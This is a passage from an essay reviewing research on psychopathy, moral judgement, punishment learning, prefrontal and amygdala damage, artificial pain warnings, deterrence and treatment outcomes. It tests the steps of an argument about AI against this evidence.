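In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) made 109 prisoners sort a list of wrongs into moral and conventional ones, to keep them from looking good by calling everything immoral. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

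In *Psychopaths and blame*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2014) objects that the new version of Blair's test gave too much help. The prisoners were told that exactly half the acts belonged in each category, so someone with no moral understanding could pick the half that people usually get most upset about. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in performance, which fits Levy's suggestion that clever participants were working from how other people talk. Prisoners with higher scores on the affective facet did worse. Levy's objection weakens the study as evidence that moral understanding is normal, but it does not restore Blair's original result, which had the opposite flaw.

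Other researchers use moral dilemmas. In the best known, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and the participant can save them by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people accept that. Far fewer would push a man off a bridge to stop the train, although the numbers are the same. Researchers call an answer utilitarian when someone accepts the killing because it saves more lives. In a different kind of test, people consider whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, then rank the importance of reasons such as the risk of prison or theider that a life is worth more than a law. People score higher if they favour general principles over self-interest.

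Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated with unusual answers at .16 on moral dilemmas and .10 on tests of moral reasoning, though the second correlation was not clearly different from zero. The average correlation was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones. This difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = .06), but it suggests that even these weak correlations may be overestimates.

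Marshall and colleagues counted utilitarian answers as the unusual ones, so a convinced utilitarian philosopher would appear to have a moral deficit. The .16 measures a slightly greater willingness to sacrifice one person for several, not a failure to understand that killing is wrong.

The same paper reports a stronger link between psychopathic traits and what people care about. In a separate analysis of questionnaires, people with more of these traits gave less weight to whether an act harms someone (−.26) and whether it is fair (−.17), and somewhat less weight to purity and authority. They may therefore know what most people consider wrong but care less about it.

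Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students both "Is it acceptable to …?" and "Would you …?" about each dilemma. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially the affective ones, were more likely to say that they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The study sampled only students, and it measured what they said they would do in hypothetical situations rather than how they acted.

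*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online experiment that compared people's own standards with their beliefs about society's standards. Its results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ somewhat in both. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found no meaningful link between offenders' total PCL-R scores and their moral decisions, but the separate facets were linked to those decisions in opposite directions.

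### Feeling, reason and the philosophers

Philosophers took up this research because it seemed to offer a natural experiment on whether moral judgement depends on feeling, as sentimentalists think. Shaun Nichols argued that people with psychopathy reason well enough but make defective moral judgements, so reason alone is not enough for moral judgement. Much of his case rested on Blair's 1995 study.

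Jesse Prinz holds that believing murder is wrong means being disposed to feel bad about it, as described in Larsen (2020), *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* Prinz imagines a woman named Mary who grows up alone without moral feelings and then reads all the great moral philosophers. She can say which acts break which principles, but on Prinz's view she has no moral beliefs until those acts disturb her. People with psychopathy would be in Mary's position, repeating moral words without holding the beliefs.

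Rationalists reply that psychopaths' reason is impaired too. Jeanette Kennett compared them with autistic people, who may have trouble reading others' feelings and yet are often deeply conscientious. She argued that if poor empathy can coexist with a strong conscience, psychopaths must lack something else, which she thought was a concern to act on reasons at all. Heidi Maibom pointed to faults in practical reason, including the narrow attention that Newman described. People who can't keep their own long-term goals in mind, or change their approach when things go wrong, will also be bad at following moral principles.

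Both sides were trying to explain a failure of moral judgement that later studies have mostly not found. If offenders with psychopathy judge much as others do, Nichols loses his main example, and the rationalists have less to explain. Prinz could answer that correct answers on a questionnaire are not real moral judgements unless they involve feeling. That reply would protect his theory, but then no test of what people say about right and wrong could count against it.

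Larsen proposes a more modest sentimentalism. Researchers have shown only that some emotions are weaker in people with psychopathy, not that they have none, so a sentimentalist should expect small differences in moral judgement rather than a total incapacity. Correlations between .10 and .16 are compatible with this view, but also with many others, and Marshall and colleagues found little sign that the affective traits in particular produced them.

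The rationalists' case depends on whether people with psychopathy fail at instrumental rationality, or choosing suitable means to one's own ends. In *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy*, Jurjako and Malatesti (2016) argue that errors in passive avoidance tasks do not establish such a failure, although they look like one because a person who wants money keeps pressing a button that loses it.

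They define instrumental rationality as the capacity to transfer motivation from an end to the means of achieving it. A man who wants to keep his poker chips, and believes that not pressing the button will keep them, should come to want not to press it. To show that this capacity has failed, an experiment has to establish that he wanted the chips, believed that not pressing was the way to keep them, and still had no motivation to hold back. The learning tasks do not establish the belief, because he may press for a bad number when he has not learned that it is bad or does not remember this in time. On this reading, the experiments show that people with psychopathy are sometimes unaware of the means to their ends.

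In a later paper, Jurjako and Malatesti add that the evidence does not show general failures of reason across contexts. The passive avoidance deficit supports this, because it appears under some rules and not others.

Maibom could accept all this and still call it a fault of reason. Ordinarily, someone who ignores a running record of his losses is reasoning badly, even if he never forms the belief that he should stop. How far the two sides disagree depends on whether rationality includes working out the means to an end as well as acting on them once known. Researchers could test whether the player believes he should stop by interrupting the card game at intervals and asking him whether the next card is likely to win and whether he would do better to stop. If he answered correctly and played on, he would have the belief without the motivation, provided that he really wanted the money.

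That proviso is hard to check outside the laboratory. Cleckley's patient who kept promising to reform could state her aim and what it required. Her relapses were irrational if she sincerely wanted to reform, but if she only mildly wanted to and wanted the stolen things more, she was choosing sensible means to a different end.

Premise one of the argument about AI therefore holds only in a weaker form. Many people with psychopathy have normal intelligence and can say what is wrong and predict its likely consequences. As a group, though, they are slightly worse at planning, restraining impulses and inferring other people's mental states, and may be worse at noticing when a rule about cheating or safety applies. The problems with planning and restraint are linked mainly to impulsive and antisocial traits, which are also the traits most likely to put people in prison samples, so studying prisoners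 who combine shallow emotion with poor self-control cannot isolate the effect of shallow emotion. To do that, researchers would need to follow people who are high in the affective traits and low in the impulsive ones, and measure how often they harm others when they could get away with it.

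## Other people who know the consequences and still do not avoid them

People with psychopathy have several unusual traits, so it is hard to tell which one makes punishment fail. If the cause is weak affect, people who dislike a penalty as much as anyone should learn to avoid it, and people who lack fear or pain should resemble people with psychopathy. But people who dislike a penalty often don't learn to avoid it, and the prediction about people who lack fear or pain is at best half right.

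### A game of planets and pirates

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, gave Australian psychology students an online game called Planets and Pirates. The player trades with two planets by clicking on them, and each click has an even chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes, ships start to arrive. A click on one planet now has a 20 per cent chance of bringing a pirate ship, which takes a fifth of the player's points six seconds later. Clicks on the other planet bring a harmless ship just as often. Half the time, the player can spend 50 points on a shield that stops an attack.

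Without a shield, a click on the dangerous planet earns 50 points on average but carries a 20 per cent chance of losing 20 per cent of the player's total, an average loss of 4 per cent. Once the player has more than 1,250 points, clicking on it therefore loses more than it earns on average. Clicks on the other planet earn just as much with no risk of loss.

After nine minutes with the ships, 43 of the 135 students strongly preferred the safe planet. The other 92 still clicked on both planets about equally and made no reliable gain in points in that time. After every three-minute block, the researchers asked the students how they felt about each part of the game and what they thought caused what. Both groups disliked losing points equally. The 92 liked winning slightly less than the 43 did, so an unusually strong desire for reward cannot explain why they kept clicking on both planets.

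Both groups also knew which ship attacked, and both clicked less while it was on the screen. But the 92 had a poor idea of which planet the ship came from. They had learned the Pavlovian contingency but not the instrumental one. Their use of the shield also did not differ reliably between the pirates and the harmless ship.

The connection is easy to miss in the game because a ship appears a second and a half after the click that triggers it, and by then a fast player may have clicked on the other planet. Students who missed the connection did not differ from those who saw it on questionnaires about impulsivity, anxiety and behavioural inhibition.

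The students rated their dislike on a slider, and the points had no value outside the game, so the two groups might still have differed in how they felt about a serious loss. The researchers also excluded 110 of the original 245 students, mostly to remove inattentive participants. The students' behaviour may also partly explain their knowledge, because a player who happens to click mainly on one planet can more easily see which ship it brings.

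In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025) dealt with this last problem by giving players the missing knowledge. They recruited 267 people from 24 countries. After three blocks with the ships, they told everyone which planet attracted the pirates and required them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Seventy people had already learned from experience to avoid that planet. Another 126 had not, but abandoned it almost completely once they were told. The remaining 71 moved away from it only partly.

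All three groups disliked the attacks about equally, so the 126 disliked the penalty a normal amount, as far as ratings can show. Their ability to act on that dislike was also normal, and they lacked only the knowledge of which act to avoid.

The 71 players are harder to explain. Zeng and colleagues call them "compulsive", but after each block the players accurately reported what they had done and said it was about the best way to earn points. Once they had the information, they corrected some of their beliefs about the danger, though they still blamed the safe planet for some of the attacks. They changed their plans less than their beliefs. This is close to a failure of instrumental rationality, except that the players apparently did not think their strategy was bad.

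Some of them may not have cared. They earned £9 an hour whatever they did, and only the top tenth of scorers received a £10 bonus, so a player who was far behind had little reason to change. The group also included disproportionately many older people, which would be odd if being in it reflected a fixed trait.

The researchers also varied the penalty. Half the players had a 40 per cent chance of attracting a pirate who took 10 per cent of their points, and half had a 10 per cent chance of attracting one who took 40 per cent. The average loss per click was the same, but players avoided the frequent small losses better than the rare large ones. Frequent losses give people more chances to notice what causes them, while making a loss larger doesn't make its cause easier to identify.

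Six months later, 128 of the players took the test again, with the planets and ships reassigned at random. The same three patterns appeared. Most people stayed in the same group, though a fair number changed. People's first results predicted their second results better than questionnaires about flexibility, habits and drinking did.

Neither experiment measured psychopathic traits, so the players' difficulty may differ from that of prisoners with psychopathy. But these results make it unsafe to infer weak affect from a failure to avoid punishment, as the third step of the argument about AI does. The 126 already disliked the pirates, and a stronger feeling about them would not obviously have helped. They needed the warning to come when they were about to click, and to point to the right planet.

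### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

A man known in the medical literature as E.V.R. was a successful professional and happily married until he had surgery for a tumour just above the eyes. Afterwards, he divorced twice and went bankrupt in business ventures that had little chance of success. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio called his condition "acquired sociopathy".

*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients like this, who have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Their IQ, memory, language, attention and logic are normal on standard tests, and they keep their social knowledge. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested one such patient, E.V.R., in 1991, he could suggest ways to handle a social problem, foresee where they would lead and reason about moral dilemmas. In their own lives, however,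 these patients choose unsuitable friends, partners and plans, and lose money and social standing. They also express and feel less emotion than expected in emotional situations.

Damasio thought the last of these problems explained the bad decisions. On his account, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores links between kinds of situation and the emotions that have accompanied them. When someone considers lending money to an unreliable friend, the link reactivates part of the bodily state that followed the last bad loan. This state, called a "somatic marker", marks the option as bad, so the person can reject it without working through every possible outcome. Without markers, all the options look about equally good, and the person has to choose by slow calculation or more or less at random.

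To test this, Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others developed the Iowa Gambling Task in 1994. The player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how they differ. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the original card order, from which the following figures come.

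| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $50 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring the bad ones, A and B. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) then recorded skin conductance during the game and stopped it at intervals to ask players what they knew. Healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from a bad deck, apparently even before they could say it was bad. The patients never developed this reaction, and some worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them. Bechara and colleagues concluded that knowledge may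 not be enough for good choices without such bodily signals.

If that is right, it supports the fourth step of the argument about AI, that reasoning without affect does not restrain. But Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players were relying on unconscious signals. The original questions were broad, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", and people may not mention a suspicion they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses, first after 20 cards and then after every ten. Most students could identify a good deck every time they were asked, and more could identify one than chose one. When they chose well, they nearly always knew enough to explain the choice.

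The sweating could then result from what players already knew, or be a reaction to the larger sums in decks A and B. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that Maia and McClelland had neither tested patients nor measured skin conductance. Maia and McClelland's results therefore do not explain why patients who know which decks are bad keep choosing them.

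The order of the cards could explain why people with ventromedial damage do poorly. After eight cards, deck B has paid $800 and deck D only $400. Deck B's $1,250 loss comes on the ninth card, so a player who has come to prefer B has to abandon what had been the best of the four decks. Deck A doesn't show an overall loss until its tenth card. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* notes that people with ventromedial damage have trouble with this kind of reversal in other tasks too. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people.

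If the patients were generally unable to mark options as bad, they should have had trouble with either order of the cards. The result fits better with difficulty giving up a choice that used to pay, although an emotional signal might normally help people do that. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, still presents the somatic marker account alongside cognitive explanations. The patients' ruined careers and marriages are better evidence than the card game that knowledge can fail to guide behaviour, but they do not show whether missing emotion is the cause.

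Even on Damasio's account, markers can bias a choice unconsciously. He also thinks the brain often simulates the bodily state without any change in the body, which he calls an "as if" loop. His theory requires an evaluation, learned from experience, that influences the choice at the right moment.

Prefrontal damage early in life seems to have wider effects than damage in adulthood. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. They had the normal basic cognitive abilities and severely impaired social behaviour seen in patients injured as adults, but they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions, which those patients do not. Emotional signals may therefore help children learn moral rules that adults can remember without them, though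 two people are too few to settle this.

### A woman without fear

A woman known as S.M. lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare disease. Her IQ, memory and language are normal. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes researchers' attempts to frighten her when she was 44. She had often told them that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them, so they took her to a shop that sold both. She held a snake for more than three minutes, stroking its scales and touching its tongue. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her they were not safe. When the researchers asked why she would want to touch something she knew was dangerous, she said she was curious.

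S.M. led a group of strangers through the dark corridors of a haunted house and startled one of the actors by poking him in the head. She rated her fear at 0 out of 10 throughout, but said she was excited. Frightening films hardly frightened her either, though she said most people would find them scary. Other films made her laugh or cry out in disgust.

S.M. has lived in a poor, high-crime area. People have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She is bad at recognising threats and at learning to stay away from dangerous situations. She said she disliked snakes and knew that they bite, but this did not hold her back as fear would have when something made her curious. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* reports the same loss of caution in twin sisters with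 similar damage, compared with 17 healthy women.

Marsh uses patients like these to support the weak-fear explanation of psychopathy, because they react weakly on many of the same fear tests as people with psychopathy. If weak fear also produced callousness, S.M. should be callous.

She does not seem to be psychopathic. *Potential effects of severe bilateral amygdala damage on psychopathic personality features* (Lilienfeld, Sauvigné and colleagues, 2018) found that she scored low on fear and self-control and high on heroism, but not high on coldheartedness or meanness. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports that she once gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger and walked several miles through a thunderstorm to comfort a friend. She has no criminal convictions.

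One piece of evidence suggests the opposite. For three months, S.M. carried a small computer that asked her at random times to rate 50 emotions. The six she consistently gave the lowest possible rating were "guilty," "ashamed" and four words for fear. Feinstein and colleagues did not collect the same ratings from healthy people, so nobody knows how unusual hers are, and most people probably do not feel guilty at a randomly chosen moment.

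Scheffer and colleagues also tested a larger group, repeatedly letting people choose between imagining what a child in a photograph was feeling and describing what the child looked like. Twenty patients with amygdala damage on one side chose the feelings 43 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 52 per cent for healthy people. These differences were not significant, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of this size, and the patients with amygdala damage still had a working amygdala on the other side.

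Without fear, S.M. is poor at protecting herself, but she appears to care about other people and does not prey on them. A lack of fear is therefore not enough to produce psychopathy, although Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that it might be necessary. Her case cannot show that people with no emotions at all would restrain themselves, because she still has most of her other emotions.

### An artificial warning for people without pain

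Some people are born unable to feel pain. Paul Brand, a surgeon at a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, treated a four-year-old girl he calls Tanya. *The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993) reports that as a toddler she bit off the tip of a finger and painted with the blood. Her parents could not persuade her to stop biting her fingers, and she laughed when they spanked her. By age eleven, she had lost both legs and most of her fingers.

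Knowing about the danger helps, but avoiding it requires constant attention. Brand also describes Jane, a Canadian student with the same condition, whose doctor said she was usually very careful. One winter, her car slid into a ditch, and she tried to lift a wheel. She heard a crack, drove herself to hospital and learned she had broken her back. A few weeks later, feeling hot in her plaster cast, she tore it off with her bare hands.

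Leprosy can have a similar effect because it destroys nerves in the hands and feet. Brand's patients walked on broken ankles and picked food out of hot coals. With a grant from the National Institutes of Health, he and his colleagues tried to build them a substitute for pain. They put pressure and temperature sensors into a glove and a sock and connected them to a device like a hearing aid. It hummed under normal pressure, buzzed at slight danger and gave a piercing sound when the patient was about to be hurt.

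The patients understood the signal and often ignored it. A man turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the alarm, assume it was false and keep turning. Blinking lights worked no better. The team then switched to electric shocks to the armpit, where patients could usually still feel pain. Some volunteers dropped out. The rest tended to treat the shocks as punishment for breaking a rule rather than as a sign that a hand was in danger.

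Brand knew the project had failed when he watched Charles, a conscientious volunteer, try to loosen a rusted bolt on a motorcycle. The shock made Charles jerk back. He looked at the bolt, reached under his shirt and disconnected a wire, forced the bolt loose, and reconnected the wire. The team gave up after five years and more than a million dollars.

Brand concluded that a warning has to be unpleasant and that the person must not be able to switch it off. His evidence is stronger for the second condition. Charles's shock was unpleasant enough to stop him, but only until he removed it. Brand's team never tried a signal that was painless but impossible to ignore, such as a wrench that slipped when the grip became too tight. The comparison between sounds and shocks was also not a fair test of whether a warning must be unpleasant, because the sensors often short-circuited and gave false alarms,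 which gave patients good reason to distrust them. Brand's account is a memoir from about twenty years later, and it does not include how many patients ignored each signal.

People can override natural pain too. Brand and Yancey describe Bob Gross, a professional basketball player who played on a badly injured ankle after a doctor injected it with a painkiller. A bone broke during the game, and he ran up and down the court twice before he collapsed. Pain protects most people because they cannot easily turn it off. People who can turn it off sometimes do so for the same reason as Charles, to finish what they are doing.

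A simpler measure worked better than the glove. Diabetes can also destroy feeling in the feet, and at a clinic in Atlanta, John Davidson found that many of his patients had lost a foot or leg after failing to notice or mention a sore. He began requiring every patient to take off their shoes and socks at each visit so that a foot specialist could check their feet, even if the patient thought nothing was wrong. By Brand's account, the clinic soon halved its amputation rate, although the patients' feet were still numb.

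## How people with psychopathic traits respond to discipline, prison and treatment

Most of the laboratory penalties were lost points, small losses of money or brief shocks. Parents and courts can impose stronger penalties and also offer rewards. Studies of families, young offenders and prisoners are less controlled than experiments, but they come closer to showing which consequences change the behavior of people with psychopathic traits.

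### Time-out and rewards

Parent training is a standard treatment for young children with serious conduct problems. Therapists teach parents to praise and reward good behaviour and to respond to bad behaviour with mild, consistent discipline. The discipline is usually time-out, in which the child spends a few minutes alone without toys or attention.

In 2005, the Australian psychologists David Hawes and Mark Dadds reported on more than 50 boys, six years old on average, whose parents took a ten-week course of this kind. Boys with callous-unemotional traits began with worse conduct problems and, even allowing for that, had poorer results six months after the course. They responded as well as the other boys to the reward-based part of the training, but they responded less to time-out and were less upset by it.

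Fleming, Neo and Briggs describe the usual explanation that fearless children find time-out less unpleasant. Time-out also works by taking away company and attention, so a child who doesn't much want either loses little. The parents also learned to use rewards first, and the boys who were going to improve easily may have done so before their parents learned to use time-out.

Callous-unemotional traits can change at that age. In a further analysis of these boys, *Stability and malleability of callous-unemotional traits during treatment for childhood conduct problems*, Hawes and Dadds found that some scored lower on the traits themselves after the training.

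Later studies did not all find a poorer response to treatment. In *Callous-Unemotional Traits and the Treatment of Conduct Problems in Childhood and Adolescence*, Hawes, Price and Dadds (2014) called the research limited and its findings mixed. In 2023, Perlstein and colleagues pooled 60 studies and found that children with and without callous-unemotional traits improved by similar amounts. Those with the traits behaved worse at both the start and end of treatment, so a clinician could easily think it had failed.

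A British study tested whether such children are drawn more by rewards or deterred less by losses. Sakki, St Clair and colleagues (2024), in *Punishment and Reward Sensitivity in Risk-Taking as Potential Mechanisms*, used data on 7,021 children. At 11, the children answered three questions about guilt, concern for others and effort at school. At 14, they played a gambling game in which they guessed whether a token was behind a red or a blue box, out of ten boxes, and bet between 5 and 95 per cent of their points. At 17, they reported their drinking and drug use.

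Children with more callous-unemotional traits bet slightly more on average (*r* = 0.12) and adjusted their bets slightly less to the odds (*r* = −0.07). Sakki and colleagues treat the larger bets as sensitivity to reward and the smaller adjustments as insensitivity to punishment. The game can't separate the two that clearly. A child who bets 90 points stands to win or lose the same amount, so a large bet could mean either eagerness to win or indifference to losing. Adjusting bets to the odds also takes some grasp of probability, and it was more closely related to verbal ability (0.17) than to callous-unemotional traits.

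Teenagers who bet more at 14 drank more often at 17 and were more likely to have used cannabis or other drugs. Those who adjusted their bets less drank slightly less often, the opposite of what one would expect if insensitivity to punishment led to drinking.

### Certainty, severity and speed

Criminologists say a penalty's deterrent effect depends on its certainty, severity and speed. A parking fine that arrives on the same day as every violation may deter more than a much larger one that arrives once a year.

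The Pathways to Desistance project has produced much of the evidence on the certainty and severity of punishment among young offenders. Its researchers followed 1,354 adolescents from the Philadelphia and Phoenix areas for seven years after a court found them guilty of a serious offence, usually a felony. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) summarises the results.

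Adolescents whom the courts sent to an institution averaged 1.2 new arrests a year, compared with 0.63 for those on probation. But courts send the riskiest offenders to institutions, and when the researchers compared adolescents with similar backgrounds and records, the difference nearly disappeared. Longer stays did not reduce offending either. Few of these adolescents can have had marked psychopathy, so people without it can also fail to respond to a longer sentence.

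The perceived certainty of being caught mattered more. Among adolescents who put their chance of being caught between 30 and 90 per cent, those who gave higher estimates offended less. Below 30 per cent, differences in perceived risk had no detectable effect on offending.

Being arrested raises a person's estimate of the risk of getting caught, as it should, but only slightly. Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, found that committing one crime and being arrested for it raised the perceived chance of being caught by 6.3 per cent, compared with getting away with it. The effect was smaller for experienced offenders, who already had plenty of evidence about the risk. Even if the rise was 6.3 percentage points, someone who had put the risk at 20 per cent would still be below the level at which it seemed to matter.

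Low estimates of the risk of arrest may also be accurate. The adolescents in Loughran and colleagues' summary admitted to between nine and thirteen offences for every arrest. Each undetected offence lowers the estimate further, so a young man could learn correctly from his experience and conclude that crime was fairly safe.

*Do individual characteristics explain variation in sanction risk updating* (Thomas, Loughran and Piquero, 2013) provides the closest evidence on whether people with psychopathic traits learn less from being arrested. After an arrest, adolescents with early behaviour problems or low verbal IQ raised their estimates of sanction risk more than others did. Early behaviour problems are only one item on Hare's checklist, and the study did not examine shallow emotion or lack of remorse. Still, if the most antisocial adolescents were generally insensitive to punishment, they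 should have raised their estimates less than others did.

Two other analyses of serious young offenders did measure psychopathic traits. Altikriti and Nedelec (2020), in *Skewed Perceptions*, found that among 987 Pathways participants, those with more of these traits viewed the risks and rewards in ways more favourable to crime. *Revisiting the generality of rational choice theory* (2020) tracked changes within 1,307 young offenders over time. Perceived rewards influenced those with elevated psychopathy more than the others, and perceived risks also deterred them more.

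The two findings are compatible. A man who thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of being caught may steal often, and stop when he thinks the chance has risen to 60 per cent. The deterrent effect may be stronger partly because people who rarely offend cannot cut down by much. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the second step of the argument about AI, that the prospect of bad consequences deters people with psychopathy only weakly. Some of them may offend because they expect to get more out of it. *Predicting the Thrill* cites evidence that adolescents in the justice system who have more psychopathic traits are more likely to find crime thrilling.

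The effects of going to court, a real sanction, also depend on callous-unemotional traits. Robertson, Frick and colleagues (*Do callous–unemotional traits moderate the effects of the juvenile justice system*, 2020) followed 1,216 boys for three years after a first arrest for a minor or moderately serious offence. The authorities sent 473 through the courts and dealt with the other 743 informally. After adjustment for earlier offending, delinquent friends and other differences, the boys who went to court had about 46 per cent more rearrests than the others.

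Boys with strong callous-unemotional traits reported a lot of offending whichever way the authorities handled their cases, while other boys offended more after going to court. Court deterred neither group, so the difference between them does not show that boys with the traits are insensitive to punishment. Robertson and colleagues suggest that these boys escaped some of the harmful effects of court, perhaps because delinquent peers influence them less.

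### Predicting misconduct and reoffending

People with high scores on Hare's checklists break more rules in prison and commit more crimes after release. In 2005, Guy and colleagues pooled 38 studies of misconduct in prisons and other institutions. Total scores correlated at 0.29 with misconduct of any kind but only at 0.17 with physical violence, and at 0.11 with physical violence in American prisons. *Predicting Institutional Violence* cites a recent umbrella review that combined meta-analyses covering about 77,000 people. Psychopathy correlated at 0.28 with outcomes such as violence and reoffending, accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation in them.

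Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial half of the checklist, accounts for most of the checklist's ability to predict later misconduct or crime. Across 95 studies with 15,826 people, the effect size (*d*) was 0.60 for Factor 2 and 0.38 for Factor 1. Part of Factor 1's apparent contribution comes from its overlap with Factor 2. If the two factors correlate at 0.5, as they usually do, Factor 2 alone would account for roughly 8.3 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and adding Factor 1 would raise this to about 8.5 per cent.

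That is partly because Factor 2 counts past offences. Four of the five items in its antisocial facet record earlier misconduct, such as juvenile delinquency. Someone with a long record is likely to offend again whatever their emotional traits, so a high score can predict crime without identifying its cause.

Questionnaires that give less weight to criminal records show a similar split. Edens, Poythress and colleagues tested 131 male prisoners with the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. Impulsive antisociality predicted misconduct moderately well, while fearless dominance was essentially unrelated to it. If weak fear were the main reason prisoners ignored the rules, the fearless ones should have committed more misconduct. Among young offenders, too, impulsivity is more strongly linked to delinquency than callous-unemotional traits are, according to *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*.

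Some researchers give Factor 1 a larger role. *Pharmacotherapy of Primary Impulsive Aggression in Violent Criminal Offenders* describes it as a strong predictor of violence and of dropping out of treatment, but notes that studies disagree about which factor predicts violence better.

### Who ends up in the studies

We can't tell from a reconviction why a man reoffended after prison. He may not have cared about prison, but he may also have acted on impulse, come home to the same debts and friends, or thought he would probably get away with it.

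Circumstances and other problems seem to have a good deal of influence on whether young offenders reoffend. *Using the biopsychosocial model for identifying subgroups of detained juveniles* sorted young detainees by their traits, problems and backgrounds. The largest group, 62 per cent of the sample, had raised scores on the emotional and behavioural traits of psychopathy but relatively few behaviour problems and little trauma. Its members had an 81 per cent chance of not reoffending within a year. The chance was 45 per cent in another group, which had lower scores on those traits but more trauma and more criminal friends.

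The psychology news site PsyPost describes research in which people with strong psychopathic traits committed fewer crimes if their parents had kept track of them. But *Influence of psychopathic traits on desistance factors from criminal behavior* followed 165 adolescent offenders for ten years and found that jobs and parenthood did not weaken the link between psychopathic traits and offending.

Prison samples make it especially hard to judge how people respond to punishment. Suppose the threat of prison deters 80 per cent of people with psychopathic traits who are tempted to commit a crime, and 90 per cent of people without them. A researcher who visits a prison will meet only people from the remaining 20 and 10 per cent, whom the threat failed to stop. The researcher could easily conclude that the threat does not deter people with psychopathic traits, when in this example it deters most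 of them.

The same selection can also hide a real difference. The threat of prison did not deter the comparison prisoners either, so people with psychopathy could look normal beside them and still be harder to deter than the general population. Studies that follow people from childhood, before any arrests, avoid both problems but usually include few people with extreme traits. In Sakki and colleagues' sample, only 0.4 per cent had the highest possible score.

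### Treatment in prison and hospital

The belief that treatment makes people with psychopathy worse comes in large part from one study. In 1992, Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier reported on a therapeutic community at a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. They compared 176 men who spent at least two years in the programme with 146 similar offenders who mostly went to prison instead, and followed them for an average of ten and a half years. The table gives the percentages who committed another violent offence.

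| Group | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| With psychopathy | 77% | 55% |
| Without psychopathy | 22% | 39% |

Rice and her colleagues suggested that the programme had taught the psychopathic men to read other people's feelings, and that the men then used this skill to exploit people. But the men were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and the researchers scored psychopathy from old files, with a cut-off of 25.

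The treatment was also very unusual. Patients ran much of it themselves, in groups that could meet for up to 80 hours a week. Some spent days locked naked in a room together, and some received LSD. Patients had little say in whether to take part. The results are a good reason not to repeat the programme, but they are weak evidence about ordinary treatment.

Later results are more encouraging. Voulgaris, Briken and Stück (2024), in *How psychopathy is associated with the level and change of impulsivity*, studied men imprisoned in Germany for sexual and other violent offences. The 168 men reassessed after about 19 months of treatment rated themselves less impulsive than before. Those with higher psychopathy scores improved at least as much as the rest. However, the threshold for a "higher" score was 15.8, far below the usual cut-off of 30, and prisoners have reasons to report improvement.

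Robertson and colleagues describe a trial of family therapy with 134 arrested adolescents. Those with strong callous-unemotional traits improved the most, although they still had the worst behaviour at the end. The therapy may not explain their greater improvement, because the trial had no untreated group and people with extreme scores tend to score closer to average the next time even without treatment.

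The best-known positive results come from the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin, a secure unit for boys whom ordinary juvenile institutions cannot manage. In 2006, Michael Caldwell and colleagues compared 56 boys treated there with 85 who received the usual services in juvenile institutions. All had high scores on the youth version of Hare's checklist. Over the next two years, the boys in the comparison group were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence in the community. A broader comparison followed 248 boys for about four and a half years. Boys in the untreated group killed 16 people in that time, while those in the treated group killed no one.

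Caldwell and his colleagues did not assign boys to Mendota at random. Many in the comparison group had spent a short time there before going back to an ordinary institution, so they may have been harder to treat. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, and the gap remained. But they worked at the centre, and independent researchers have yet to show that the programme works as well elsewhere.

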